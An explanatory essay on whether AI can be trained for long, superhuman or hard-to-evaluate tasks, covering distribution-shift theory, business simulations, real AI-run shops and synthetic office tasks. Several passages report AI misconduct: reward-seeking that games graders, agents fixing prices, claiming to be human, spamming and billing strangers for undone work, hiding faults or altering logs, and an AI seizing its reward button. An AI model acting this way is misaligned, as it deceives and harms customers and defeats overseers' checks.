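# Can AI be trained on tasks like the long, superhuman and hard-to-evaluate ones it will be given?

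## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI developers make their systems good at most jobs through practice. A system attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and a training procedure adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. Practice works best on tasks that are quick to attempt and easy to score. Some of the work that people would most like to hand over is slow or hard to score, such as running a company for ten years or deciding whether a more capable AI is safe to release. A system given such work will have practised mostly on other tasks, and it is an open question how well its results on those tasks predict its performance on this work.

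A laboratory might want an AI system to design an experiment that shows whether another model behaves honestly. Experiment designs have no answer key, so the laboratory could instead train the system to predict the results of honesty tests that researchers have already run. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives this example. Designing the experiment is the *target task*, the one the developers want the system to do once deployed. Predicting the known results is the *training proxy*, a shorter, easier or more reliably graded task that stands in for the target during training.

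The general argument goes like this:

1. Some valuable tasks are long, beyond any human, or hard to evaluate.
2. These properties prevent a system from getting enough practice with reliable grades.
3. Developers therefore train on proxies.
4. The situations a system meets in use then differ from those it met in training.
5. So good results in training do not by themselves establish good results in use.

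Someone could accept all five steps and still expect the system to do well, since the conclusion is only about what a training score is evidence for. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is also its least precise part, because length, superhuman difficulty and poor grading make practice harder in quite different ways, and one of them sometimes hardly makes it harder.

### What gets in the way of practice

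The three properties often occur together, but each also occurs alone. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), for example, describes 403 realistic professional tasks that are long but neither superhuman nor hard to evaluate. A successful attempt typically takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool use, and a program grades it by inspecting the files at the end.

A *superhuman task* is one that no human can do at the required level. One example is fitting eleven equal hexagons into a smaller outer hexagon than any person has managed. A program can nevertheless check a proposed packing immediately. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei discusses this puzzle as one that suited AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks on a large scale.

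A task is *hard to evaluate* when the available judges, human or automatic, often cannot tell a good result from a bad one. An essay full of factual claims can be hard to evaluate because, as Wei points out, checking every claim may take longer than writing the essay. A grader with only ten minutes will pass some essays that ought to fail.

High stakes are a fourth obstacle, separate from a task being long, superhuman or hard to evaluate. Shutting down a failing reactor is quick, trained people can do it, and everyone can see whether it worked. But nobody can let an AI learn to do it by failing a thousand times. In a 2022 essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training has to be safe and cheap, while the decisive use of a powerful AI is neither.

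"Long" has two senses. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires. It distinguishes this from how much text a model can take in at once and from whether the system around the model remembers anything between sessions. The other sense is the delay before anyone knows the result. Wei's example is a novel diet, which can be proposed in one sentence but takes years to test for benefits. The office tasks have many steps but are graded immediately. A *long-horizon task* may be long in either sense. *Time horizon* measures the system rather than the task. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

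The two senses cause different problems because of how training works. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score higher. Each complete attempt is called a *rollout*. The score is a *verifiable reward* if a program can compute it reliably, for example by running tests on code or checking a proof. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) gives the standard form for agents. Given a task $x$, the model produces a trajectory $\tau$ of alternating actions and observations, a verifier returns a reward $R(x,\tau)$ of 0 or 1, and training adjusts the model to raise the average reward over tasks and rollouts. A common method compares each rollout with a group of others on the same task. If the whole group fails, the scores are all equal and the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from.

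That happens easily when a task has many steps. Suppose a task takes 500 steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and no mistake can be undone. The model then completes $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, of its rollouts, and a group of 16 has roughly a one in ten chance of containing a success. At 1,000 steps, that chance is below one in a thousand. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so their success rate falls more slowly. Still, Chen and colleagues report the same pattern across the literature, with a single pass-or-fail result becoming less informative as the number of steps grows.

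One remedy is to reward partial progress. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems so hard that training made no progress when only the final outcome was rewarded. Training made some progress when partial solutions were rewarded segment by segment. The method needs a reference solution for each problem. People can usually supply one for work they already do, but one may not exist for a superhuman task. The graders for the office tasks don't need a reference solution because they give credit for each condition the finished files satisfy, so files that satisfy eight out of ten conditions still earn partial credit.

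Delayed feedback is a separate problem, and partial credit helps with it only if some of the credit arrives early. Thousands of copies of a model can practise in parallel, but each update has to wait for the results of the rollouts it uses. A training run with 1,000 successive updates and a one-week wait before each would take about 19 years.

Wei proposes "verifier's law", a rule of thumb that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the ease of verifying solutions. Training goes best when people agree on what a good solution is, when checks take seconds and many can run at once, and when the checks closely track real quality and rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed. Wei also notes that benchmarks rarely become popular if they are hard to check. The evidence therefore includes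 few of the hard-to-check tasks needed to test the law.

Even so, the conditions help sort the obstacles. A delayed result violates the speed condition, and a hard-to-evaluate task violates the agreement and accuracy conditions. Superhuman difficulty violates none of them. It rules out human demonstrations and often human graders, but practice can continue past the human level if a program can grade the task and the model succeeds at least occasionally, so premise 2 is false for superhuman tasks that meet those two requirements.

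Where the premise holds, developers have several options. They can rely on *easy-to-hard generalization*, meaning good performance on hard problems after training only on easier ones. They can try *scalable oversight*, a family of methods that help weaker judges evaluate work they could not assess unaided, in the hope of making the target task gradable. They can also use *online learning*, continued training on data from actual use, to bring the training situations closer to the real ones. Online learning can proceed only as fast as results come in, and only where early mistakes are tolerable.

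### From training scores to results in use

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. To make this exact, let $p(x)$ be the probability that situation $x$ comes up in training and $q(x)$ the probability that it comes up in use. In the simplest kind of shift, *covariate shift*, these probabilities differ while the right answer in each situation stays the same. Write $L(x)$ for the system's average loss in situation $x$, which could be its failure rate. The expected loss in use is then

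$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[L(x)] = \sum_x q(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L(x)\right].$$

So a developer who knows both sets of probabilities can work out the loss in use from training data alone, by weighting each training situation by $q(x)/p(x)$. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The method requires $p(x)$ to be above zero wherever $q(x)$ is, because otherwise the ratio is undefined.

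To see how much that condition matters, suppose a programming assistant was trained on short jobs but its users also give it long ones.

| Length of job | Share of training, $p$ | Share of use, $q$ | Weight, $q/p$ | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 5% |
| One day | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 20% |
| Three months | 0% | 20% | undefined | unknown |

The failure rate in training is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. Reweighting the one-hour and one-day jobs to match their shares in use gives 0.3 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 11.5%. This corrects for part of the difference between training and use, but it leaves out the three-month jobs. If the assistant fails at a share $u$ of those, its true failure rate in use is 11.5% + 0.2$u$, which can be anywhere from 11.5% to 31.5%. Nothing in the training record narrows that range.

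Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove the general result that if a model is used in situations that never occur in training, the reweighted loss is lower than the true one, provided every loss is above zero. In a small experiment, a classifier had to separate red points from blue ones in a grid of four squares, with training data from only the left two. Reweighting worked well on all four squares in one version of the problem and failed completely in another. Their proposed method worked in both versions by also training on just one labelled point from each of the two missing squares.

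Adding a few long jobs to the training set makes the weight finite, but it can still be very large. If three-month jobs made up 0.1% of training, each would count 200 times, and in a run of 10,000 rollouts just ten of them would determine a fifth of the estimate. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses ratios that grow without limit, which remain a research problem.

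The identity also assumes that $L(x)$ is known. On a hard-to-evaluate task, the developer has only the grader's estimate of it. If graders miss a third of failures, a true failure rate of 20% appears to be about 13%, and reweighting does not correct that error. A hard-to-evaluate task can therefore mislead the developer even when training and use are identical, so this problem does not depend on premise 4.

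What can a developer conclude with no graded target tasks at all? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, answered this for a simple learning problem, sorting inputs into two classes. One of their examples is a spam filter that has learned from one group of users' mail (the source, $S$) and must now serve a new user (the target, $T$). For any rule $h$ that the learner might choose from its class of rules $H$,

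$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

$\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates on source and target. The term $d$ measures the distance between the two kinds of mail. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in $H$, between how often the two rules disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. Unlabelled mail is enough to estimate $d$, and the full theorem adds a term for the error of estimating it from a finite sample. In experiments on Amazon product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues approximated $d$ by training a classifier to tell reviews of one kind of product from reviews of another. The better the classifier does, the further apart the two kinds are. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source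 and target error that any single rule in $H$ can achieve.

The proof compares $h$ with that best rule, $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the corresponding error rates and $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ gives the bound.

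$\lambda$ is hard to estimate because one of its two terms is an error rate on the target, and measuring that takes labelled target examples. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough of those to estimate $\lambda$ would not need to carry a rule over from elsewhere. In their experiments with product reviews, they treated $\lambda$ as negligible, which was reasonable because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for a book as for a deep fryer. But that justification depends on knowing something about reviews, and they could not have got it from unlabelled text. Even with $\lambda$ set aside, the bound was too loose to use. With book or DVD reviews as the source and clothing reviews as the target, the distance alone was well over a half, which is higher than the error rate of a coin toss.

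*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that without labelled target examples, neither a small distance alone nor a small $\lambda$ alone guarantees that any algorithm will succeed, even under covariate shift. In one of its constructions, source and target points alternate along a line. Every source point is labelled 0 and every target point is labelled 1. The learner can only choose a cut-off, predicting 1 below it and 0 above. However close together the points are, a learner that sees only the source labels will predict 0 almost everywhere and get almost every target point wrong.

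These theorems concern two-way classification, and they omit an important feature of agents, whose actions help determine which situations they meet next. The question behind $\lambda$, whether any single way of working succeeds at both the one-day job and the three-month job, still applies to agents. The developer can't answer it from unlabelled examples of three-month jobs, and lacks graded ones.

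A distribution shift removes the guarantee that a system will work, but it doesn't imply that the system will fail. In the same paper that contains the impossibility proofs, Ben-David and colleagues remark that learning clearly does transfer between domains, in animals and people as well as in machines. It also transfers in language-model agents, at least when the shift is moderate. The models in *Tev* (2026) were trained on 1,170 synthetic computer environments and also improved on outside tasks of different horizons.

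Dividing tasks into "in distribution" and "out of distribution" is too coarse, because it matters both how far a task lies from the training data and in which direction. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a blog post from January 2026, illustrates this with a network that learns to recognize forks. If it trains on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but lies between familiar examples. A six-tined fork lies outside the training range on one dimension. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, lies outside it on several dimensions at once, so good performance would be much more surprising. If a system has trained on one-day jobs, a three-month job is like the six-tined fork if only the length changes. Usually the grader, the stakes and the people involved change too, which makes the job more like the wooden fork.

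### Skill and motives

The loss in these formulas combines two kinds of failure. A system may lack the ability to do a task, as when it can write a good program in a day but loses track of a three-month project. Or it may have the ability but use it in a way its developers did not intend.

Suppose two systems have the same excellent training record, but one has learned to do what the user wants and the other has learned *reward-seeking*, which means acting to get a high score from the grader, whether or not that is what the user or developer wants. The two behave alike on tasks where the grader catches every fault, so we can't use scores from those tasks to distinguish them. When the grader misses some faults, the helpful system still does the work, while the reward-seeker does whatever will look finished to the grader.

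Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, discusses this aim in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025. He argues that a model must behave well for the right reasons in the situations people can check, because only then can they be confident about the situations they can't. He adds that the bad motives researchers had found so far were the easy ones to deal with, since people could verify them directly, often by reading the model's written reasoning.

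Skill and motives therefore need separate measurements. A loss of skill tends to be visible, because the software crashes or the forecast is wrong. A system that keeps its skill but has bad motives can produce work that looks better than honest work, especially when the work is hard to evaluate. Evidence that a system's skill has carried over to a new kind of task doesn't show that its motives are good, and the retained skill makes a mistake about them more harmful.

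### Four questions for any case

How far the argument applies to a particular task depends on four questions of fact.

1. *Can developers train on the target task itself?* They need enough attempts, with grades that track real quality, at a bearable cost in time, money and damage. The answer may be "in part".
2. *What do they use in its place?* The proxy may be a shorter version of the task, a simulation, a set of past cases with known outcomes, or a neighbouring task with a better grader.
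3. *What shifts between training and use?* The number of steps may change, or the delay, the difficulty, the grader or the stakes, and it matters whether use lies between familiar cases or beyond them.
4. *Has anyone measured how well skill and motives carry over?* A good score on fresh tasks of the training kind does not count. The office-work collection has 40 tasks set aside in this way, drawn from the same distribution as the 363 training tasks, so a score on them estimates source error and leaves the rest of the bound untouched. Measuring transfer takes graded target tasks, or a close stand-in to which somebody knows the answer.

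A "no" to the last question can mean that nobody has run the experiment yet, which more time and money could fix. It can also mean that nobody could grade the result, in which case more experiments of the same kind will not help.

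## Running a company: results that take years

A chief executive chooses which market to enter, whom to hire and what to tell investors, and it can take years to find out whether those choices were good. In a 2020 essay on the dangers of advanced AI, the researcher Richard Ngo used this job as an example of work that developers probably can't teach an AI through practice.

### Too much context, too few executives

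Ngo distinguishes two approaches to building capable systems. In the *task-based* approach, developers optimize a system for each task separately. Ngo compares this to electricity, a general technology that still needs a specific design for every use. The RL systems that had mastered games such as Go and StarCraft by 2020 were built this way. In the *generalization-based* approach, a system uses what it learned on some tasks to do new ones with little or no further training. Ngo's example is GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that learned only to predict the next word and then set records on many other language tasks. The two approaches are ends of a spectrum. For example, when a game-playing system trains against itself and then faces humans, who play differently, this could count as the same task or a new one.

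Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful, as in driving and perhaps most of medicine and law. A chief executive's work is different because every decision depends on the industry, the company's size and culture, its competitors, the governments it deals with, and how all of these will change over decades. Ngo thought it virtually impossible to simulate all that the way developers simulate a game. There are also very few real executives to learn from, and RL often needs billions of steps for much simpler tasks. He thought a huge engineering effort might one day train an AI executive directly, but he expected systems that generalize to come first. They would learn to plan and to pick up new skills quickly on data-rich tasks, and would then adapt to running a company. Human executives generalize in much the same way, since neither evolution nor childhood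 trained them to run a corporation.

The records of real executives are also weak practice material because they show what followed from the decisions they made, but not what would have followed from the alternatives. A forecasting system can practise on past events because its forecasts would not have changed them, whereas an executive's decisions are meant to change what happens.

### What a long delay does to learning

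A thousand successive training updates take about 42 days if the results of each take an hour to arrive, and a thousand years if they take a year, however many companies run in parallel. A developer could start a new batch of companies every week and get weekly results after the first year. But those results would reflect the decisions of a model that was a year out of date, and testing anything learned from them would take another year. Ten years of this would allow only about ten rounds of trying something, seeing how it turned out and building on it. To go faster, the developer has to use a training proxy, either by grading early signs of success, such as this quarter's sales, or by using a simulation in which a year passes in hours.

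Long rollouts also use a lot of computing power for each grade. The philosopher Toby Ord works out the consequences in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it passed or failed supplies on average

$$I(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is at most one bit, when $p$ is a half, and at a success rate of 1% it is only 0.08. When a model instead learns by predicting text, every token (a word or piece of a word) can supply up to 16 bits early in training, and about 3 later on. Ord estimates that the AI systems of 2025 wrote about a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. Training on such tasks with pass-or-fail grades therefore gave less than one bit per million tokens, and the ratio gets worse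 as tasks get longer.

Ord calls this a ceiling on what a model could learn, and the model may learn far less. Partial credit raises the ceiling, and one bit about whether a plan worked may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a hasty online comment. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to related claims by Ord about the cost of scaling up RL, adds that there is little data and that RL has probably become much more efficient since 2025. A company's profit can also provide more than one bit, but it depends partly on luck, and a good executive can lose money in a recession.

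A single profit figure at the end doesn't show which of a thousand decisions earned the money. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this problem, describes agents that settled into repetitive, safe behaviour when they received only one score per episode. It also cautions that training doesn't always get noisier in proportion to the length of the episode.

There is even a theorem on the other side. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, considered a learner in a world with $S$ possible states and $A$ possible actions, where each episode lasts $H$ steps. Rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 per episode. An earlier conjecture held that the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal strategy must grow at least in proportion to some power of $H$. Wang and colleagues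 disproved it by giving an algorithm that needs at most

$$\text{poly}\!\left(S,\,A,\,\log H,\,\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon},\,\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The number of strategies the algorithm has to compare grows with $H$, but the number of episodes depends only on the logarithm of that. It saves episodes by recording what happened each time it took a given action in a given state. It can then string these records together into realistic episodes for strategies it has not tried.

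*Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed $H$ from the count entirely, but made the count grow much faster with $S$ and $A$. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) then gave an algorithm that also runs in a reasonable time, and whose guaranteed limit on total losses during learning does not depend on $H$.

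These results don't make it practical to train an executive by trial and error. They are stated in numbers of episodes, and a ten-year episode still takes ten years. The learner also treats states as unrelated, so it has to learn about each one separately. Describing a real company would take far more than 20 yes-or-no facts, but even 20 would give about a million states. With ten possible actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the known lower bound of order $SA/\varepsilon^2$ would then be roughly a billion episodes in the worst case.

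The theorem therefore supports Ngo's diagnosis. The variety of situations and the wait for results rule out direct practice, while the number of decisions matters much less. A system that recognizes a new situation as similar to an old one can avoid most of those billion episodes, but then its success depends on generalization. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines one form of generalization, in which a system trained only to reach nearby goals also gets better at reaching distant ones.

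### Simulated companies

Developers can now simulate parts of an executive's job. In Andon Labs' test *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine, finds suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email and sets its own prices. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, and the record had been rising by about $822 a month. One run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, so by Ord's reckoning a pass-or-fail grade would provide at most one bit of information for the whole run.

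In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) built a test closer to Ngo's example. A model runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it must infer both from sales records and social media. Costs are immediate, but the benefits may take weeks. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu ran 16 models three times each. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with, and four went bankrupt every time.

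| Who ran the company | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

The fixed rules did better than every model. They kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. But Chen, Narasimhan and Liu had found the best settings for the rules by trying many combinations in the simulator, and the models had no such practice. The comparison shows how valuable it is to practice the target task repeatedly, which isn't possible in a real market because nobody can replay the same 500 days.

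When Chen, Narasimhan and Liu cut the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested made a profit. They conclude that models are also weak at coordinating many decisions towards a short-term goal. But a company that starts with no customers may need more than 50 days to recover what it spends on finding them.

A developer could avoid the thousand-year wait by training a model in either simulator, but the model would learn the simulator's version of business. In *CEO-Bench*, the product is little more than a number for quality and customers subscribe according to a formula, so the company never has to decide what to make. In *Vending-Bench*, language models play the suppliers, and Chen, Narasimhan and Liu object that these simulated suppliers can reward promises no real supplier would believe. A model trained there would tend to learn to exploit weaknesses like this.

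A bank balance also leaves out how the model earned the money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which three models ran competing machines, could email each other, and began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Real companies can face prosecution for fixing prices, but often years later, so a score taken after one year would count the extra profit as success.

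### Businesses with real money

Trials in the real world have gone worse so far. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the shop lost money at first, staff talked the model into steep discounts, and it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In a later trial at a newspaper's offices, one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The kiosk started with $1,000 and, Futurism reported, went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), journalists had manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock. Andon Labs drew on its experience with real machines when it added dishonest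 suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to *Vending-Bench 2*.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna, with a budget of $100,000 and two human employees. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, the design and the staff, but forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day. People signed the lease and helped with permits. The rent alone is $90,000 a year, and by September the shop was losing money fast and a visiting reporter found no customers. Andon Labs also gave another agent a café in Stockholm, which started better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers only the café's first two weeks, when curiosity about an AI-run business may have brought in many of the customers.

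Other trials used more models but lasted only days. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, and almost all of them had paused themselves for most of that time. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. If some recipients had paid, the fraud would have looked like the best strategy when judged by three days' revenue, because complaints and refunds usually take longer than that.

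The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), has the strongest models and the clearest rules. Three models each devised and started five online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000 and could not contact strangers uninvited. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing and turned away paying customers.

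A model that spent nothing would have beaten all three. Spending nothing is the best way to maximize profit over 77 hours, because advertising costs money immediately and a reputation takes months to build, but it guarantees failure over a year. A developer who used three-day profit as the reward would train the model to do nothing, even though the businesses, customers and money were all real.

We can't tell from these results how well a score in simulation predicts performance in a real company. Finding out would require running the same models in the same kind of business, both simulated and real, for long enough to see the consequences. The existing trials differ in almost everything: one established vending machine for a simulated year, a newly invented online shop for three days, and a real boutique with human staff to fall back on. That experiment is feasible over a year, because the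 bank balance at the end is easy to check. But the results of a ten-year strategy would come long after the model that produced it was obsolete.

### Leaving strategy to people

Companies may not need an AI chief executive. In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubted that a company run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. A developer can grade an engineer's design on its own merits and train on the grades, but can judge a corporate strategy only once a company carries it out. Barak and Edelman also argued that extra intelligence helps less as plans reach further ahead. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones over days, but over long enough periods neither does better than the seasonal average, and Barak and Edelman expected the same of markets and politics. As evidence, they cited Swedish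 army entrance tests in which future executives scored lower than future members of some less well-paid professions.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that AI's comparative advantage would probably lie in short, well-defined decisions, but thought the test scores proved almost nothing, because executives also need experience and abilities the tests don't measure, and companies don't always choose the best candidate. Executives' high pay suggests that skill in the job matters a great deal. Another critic, Vanessa Kosoy, objected to the comparison with weather. Weather stays within fixed limits, but wealth and technology can keep growing, so an early advantage need not fade.

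The results from *CEO-Bench* fit both views. Simple rules beat sophisticated models over 500 days, as Barak and Edelman might have predicted. But the designers loosely estimate that a company in their simulation could earn at most $2.2 billion or so, about 140 times what the rules earned, though this assumes knowledge that no player has. If even a small part of that gap can be closed, better long-term judgement would be worth a lot.

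Christiano disagreed mainly about whether people could safely supervise the short tasks. In his example, an AI writes software for a business. Its managers could grade its reasoning, by reading the code and asking it to explain its choices, or grade outcomes, by running the code and watching what users say in the first hour. Grading outcomes usually gets better results, particularly when the AI knows more than its managers, but it also rewards software that hides faults, alters logs or suppresses complaints. If the managers discover this months later and train against it, the AI may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering they would eventually notice. In the second case, training on short tasks has produced a system that plans around the distant future. Christiano guessed that there was roughly a 40% chance of this becoming a significant problem if developers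 kept using similar methods.

Barak replied that a well-run company would divide the work. One AI would propose a change and promise a specific improvement, such as a faster website. Others would write and test the code, and people would check whether the website got faster, which they could do without understanding the code. Christiano also expected companies to work this way, but he compared the managers to people with no technical training overseeing senior engineers at Amazon who care only about looking good today. If two engineers disagreed about whether a test was misleading, the managers would have no good way to decide.

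The same choice arises for an AI that sets strategy. A board could grade the AI's plan today by judging the reasoning, so training would not have to wait years for each result. But the task would then be hard to evaluate, because the grade would be the board's opinion, and a plan can persuade a board and still be wrong.

### Success without practice

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks the argument from delayed feedback would rule out things people have already done. If a system could learn long tasks only by repeating them, people could not have landed on the moon. They did so without having practised moon landings, using the same kind of brain that humans have had for millennia. Some people also decide to make a billion dollars and succeed, although they have never done it before.

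Byrnes describes how someone might give an AI such a task. The owner hands it an account holding $100,000 and promises to press a reward button once the account has yielded $1 billion. The owner waits another year before pressing it, so that lawyers, accountants and the police have time to discover any wrongdoing. The AI needs to be motivated by the reward and able to make and carry out long plans, which it could have learned to do elsewhere rather than through a thousand previous attempts at this task.

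The example of human executives is a good objection to anyone who claims that AI can't run a company because it can't practise running one. Ngo doesn't claim that, and he uses the example himself to argue for generalization. It is weaker evidence about any particular system. Many people set out to get rich and few make a billion, and investors find out which ones can largely by letting the others fail. Founders also adjust their plans every week as customers respond, which is a form of online learning. A developer who has one AI and no record of similar attempts can't tell in advance whether it resembles the founders who succeed.

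Byrnes does not think the reward button is safe. He assumes that the AI cares only about the button and cannot yet steal it or manipulate its owner. Under those assumptions, he expects the arrangement to earn enormous profits until the AI becomes capable enough to take the button.

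## Office and software work: long tasks with checkable results

A program can often check office or software work as soon as it is finished, for example by comparing the figures in a spreadsheet with the correct ones or running tests on new code. By contrast, it can take years to find out whether an executive chose well. Office and software jobs may take hundreds of steps, but developers can still train AI on them directly if they have enough such jobs and know what a correct result looks like for each.

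Writing these tasks by hand is slow. *Explorer-Zero* notes that producing the data for AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents, took five months. Researchers have therefore begun to build tasks automatically. It is hard to make a task long enough to be worth practising while still knowing exactly what the right answer is.

### Starting from the answer

*Tev* describes a method that works backwards from the answer. In one of its tasks, an agent receives six months of messy sales data from a shop and has to build a clean database and two accurate summary files. A program creates the task in six steps:

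1. It invents a complete and consistent shop, with all its customers, products and transactions. This hidden "latent world" serves as the answer key.
2. It plans the damage, choosing exactly which records it will corrupt and how.
3. It maps out the stages of the repair and which stages depend on which. The agent must reconcile the sales records before loading them, for example. The longest chain of dependent stages determines how long the task is.
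4. It writes the shop's data into ordinary files and confirms that it can recover the whole shop from them.
5. It carries out the planned damage by duplicating records, for instance, or mixing up categories. All the damage is reversible, so an agent can still work out the correct answer from the files it receives.
6. It writes the agent's instructions and keeps the checks hidden. Some checks make sure that a plausible but outdated result fails.

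Automatic tests then screen out faulty tasks. One of them tries 14 ways of cheating, all of which must score zero.

Because the program knows the correct state after every stage, it can also grade unfinished work. It gives the agent's files a score between 0 and 1 for each stage, and no stage can score higher than the stages it depends on. An agent therefore gets no credit for a neat summary of unreconciled data. The weighted total of these scores is the agent's progress, $\Phi$, which runs from 0 to 1. The reward for a rollout $\tau$ that ends with the files in state $s_T$ is

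$$R(\tau) = \mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ passes}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T).$$

The first term is 1 if the agent submits its work and the work passes a strict final check, and 0 otherwise. A complete success earns 1.25, and a failed attempt can earn at most 0.25.

In one group of eight rollouts on a task of this kind, a pass-or-fail grade would have given all eight zero. Two agents submitted incomplete databases, and five reached the limit on how much text the model could handle. The eighth built a complete database but never submitted it. Training can use these differences because the progress scores reflect them.

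*Tev* uses Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. After training on the synthetic tasks, a mid-sized open model raised its success rate from 9% to 14% on 22 tasks from version 3.0 and from 4% to 10% on 18 tasks from version 4.0. Each of these test tasks takes an expert about eight hours. The training tasks are smaller. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast commercial model, typically spent about 12 minutes on one, although an agent does more in a minute than a person does. Some of the skill therefore carried over to longer work, but the trained model still failed at least 86% of the time.

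Training a larger model in the same way raised its score on version 4.0 from 29% to 37%. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts stayed at 56%, so training mostly made it more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

Unlike in these synthetic tasks, nobody keeps an undamaged copy of a real shop's records, and real damage is often irreversible. Sometimes the right response is to report that the figure is lost. An agent that has practised only on solvable puzzles has had no reason to learn that, and making the puzzles longer would not give it one.

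### When a program cannot grade everything

Some long tasks have no exact answer key. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent to reproduce machine-learning research. The agent reads a paper, then writes and runs code to repeat its experiments, without access to the original code. One AI model writes a grading rubric from the paper and the original code, and a second model scores the agent's code against the rubric.

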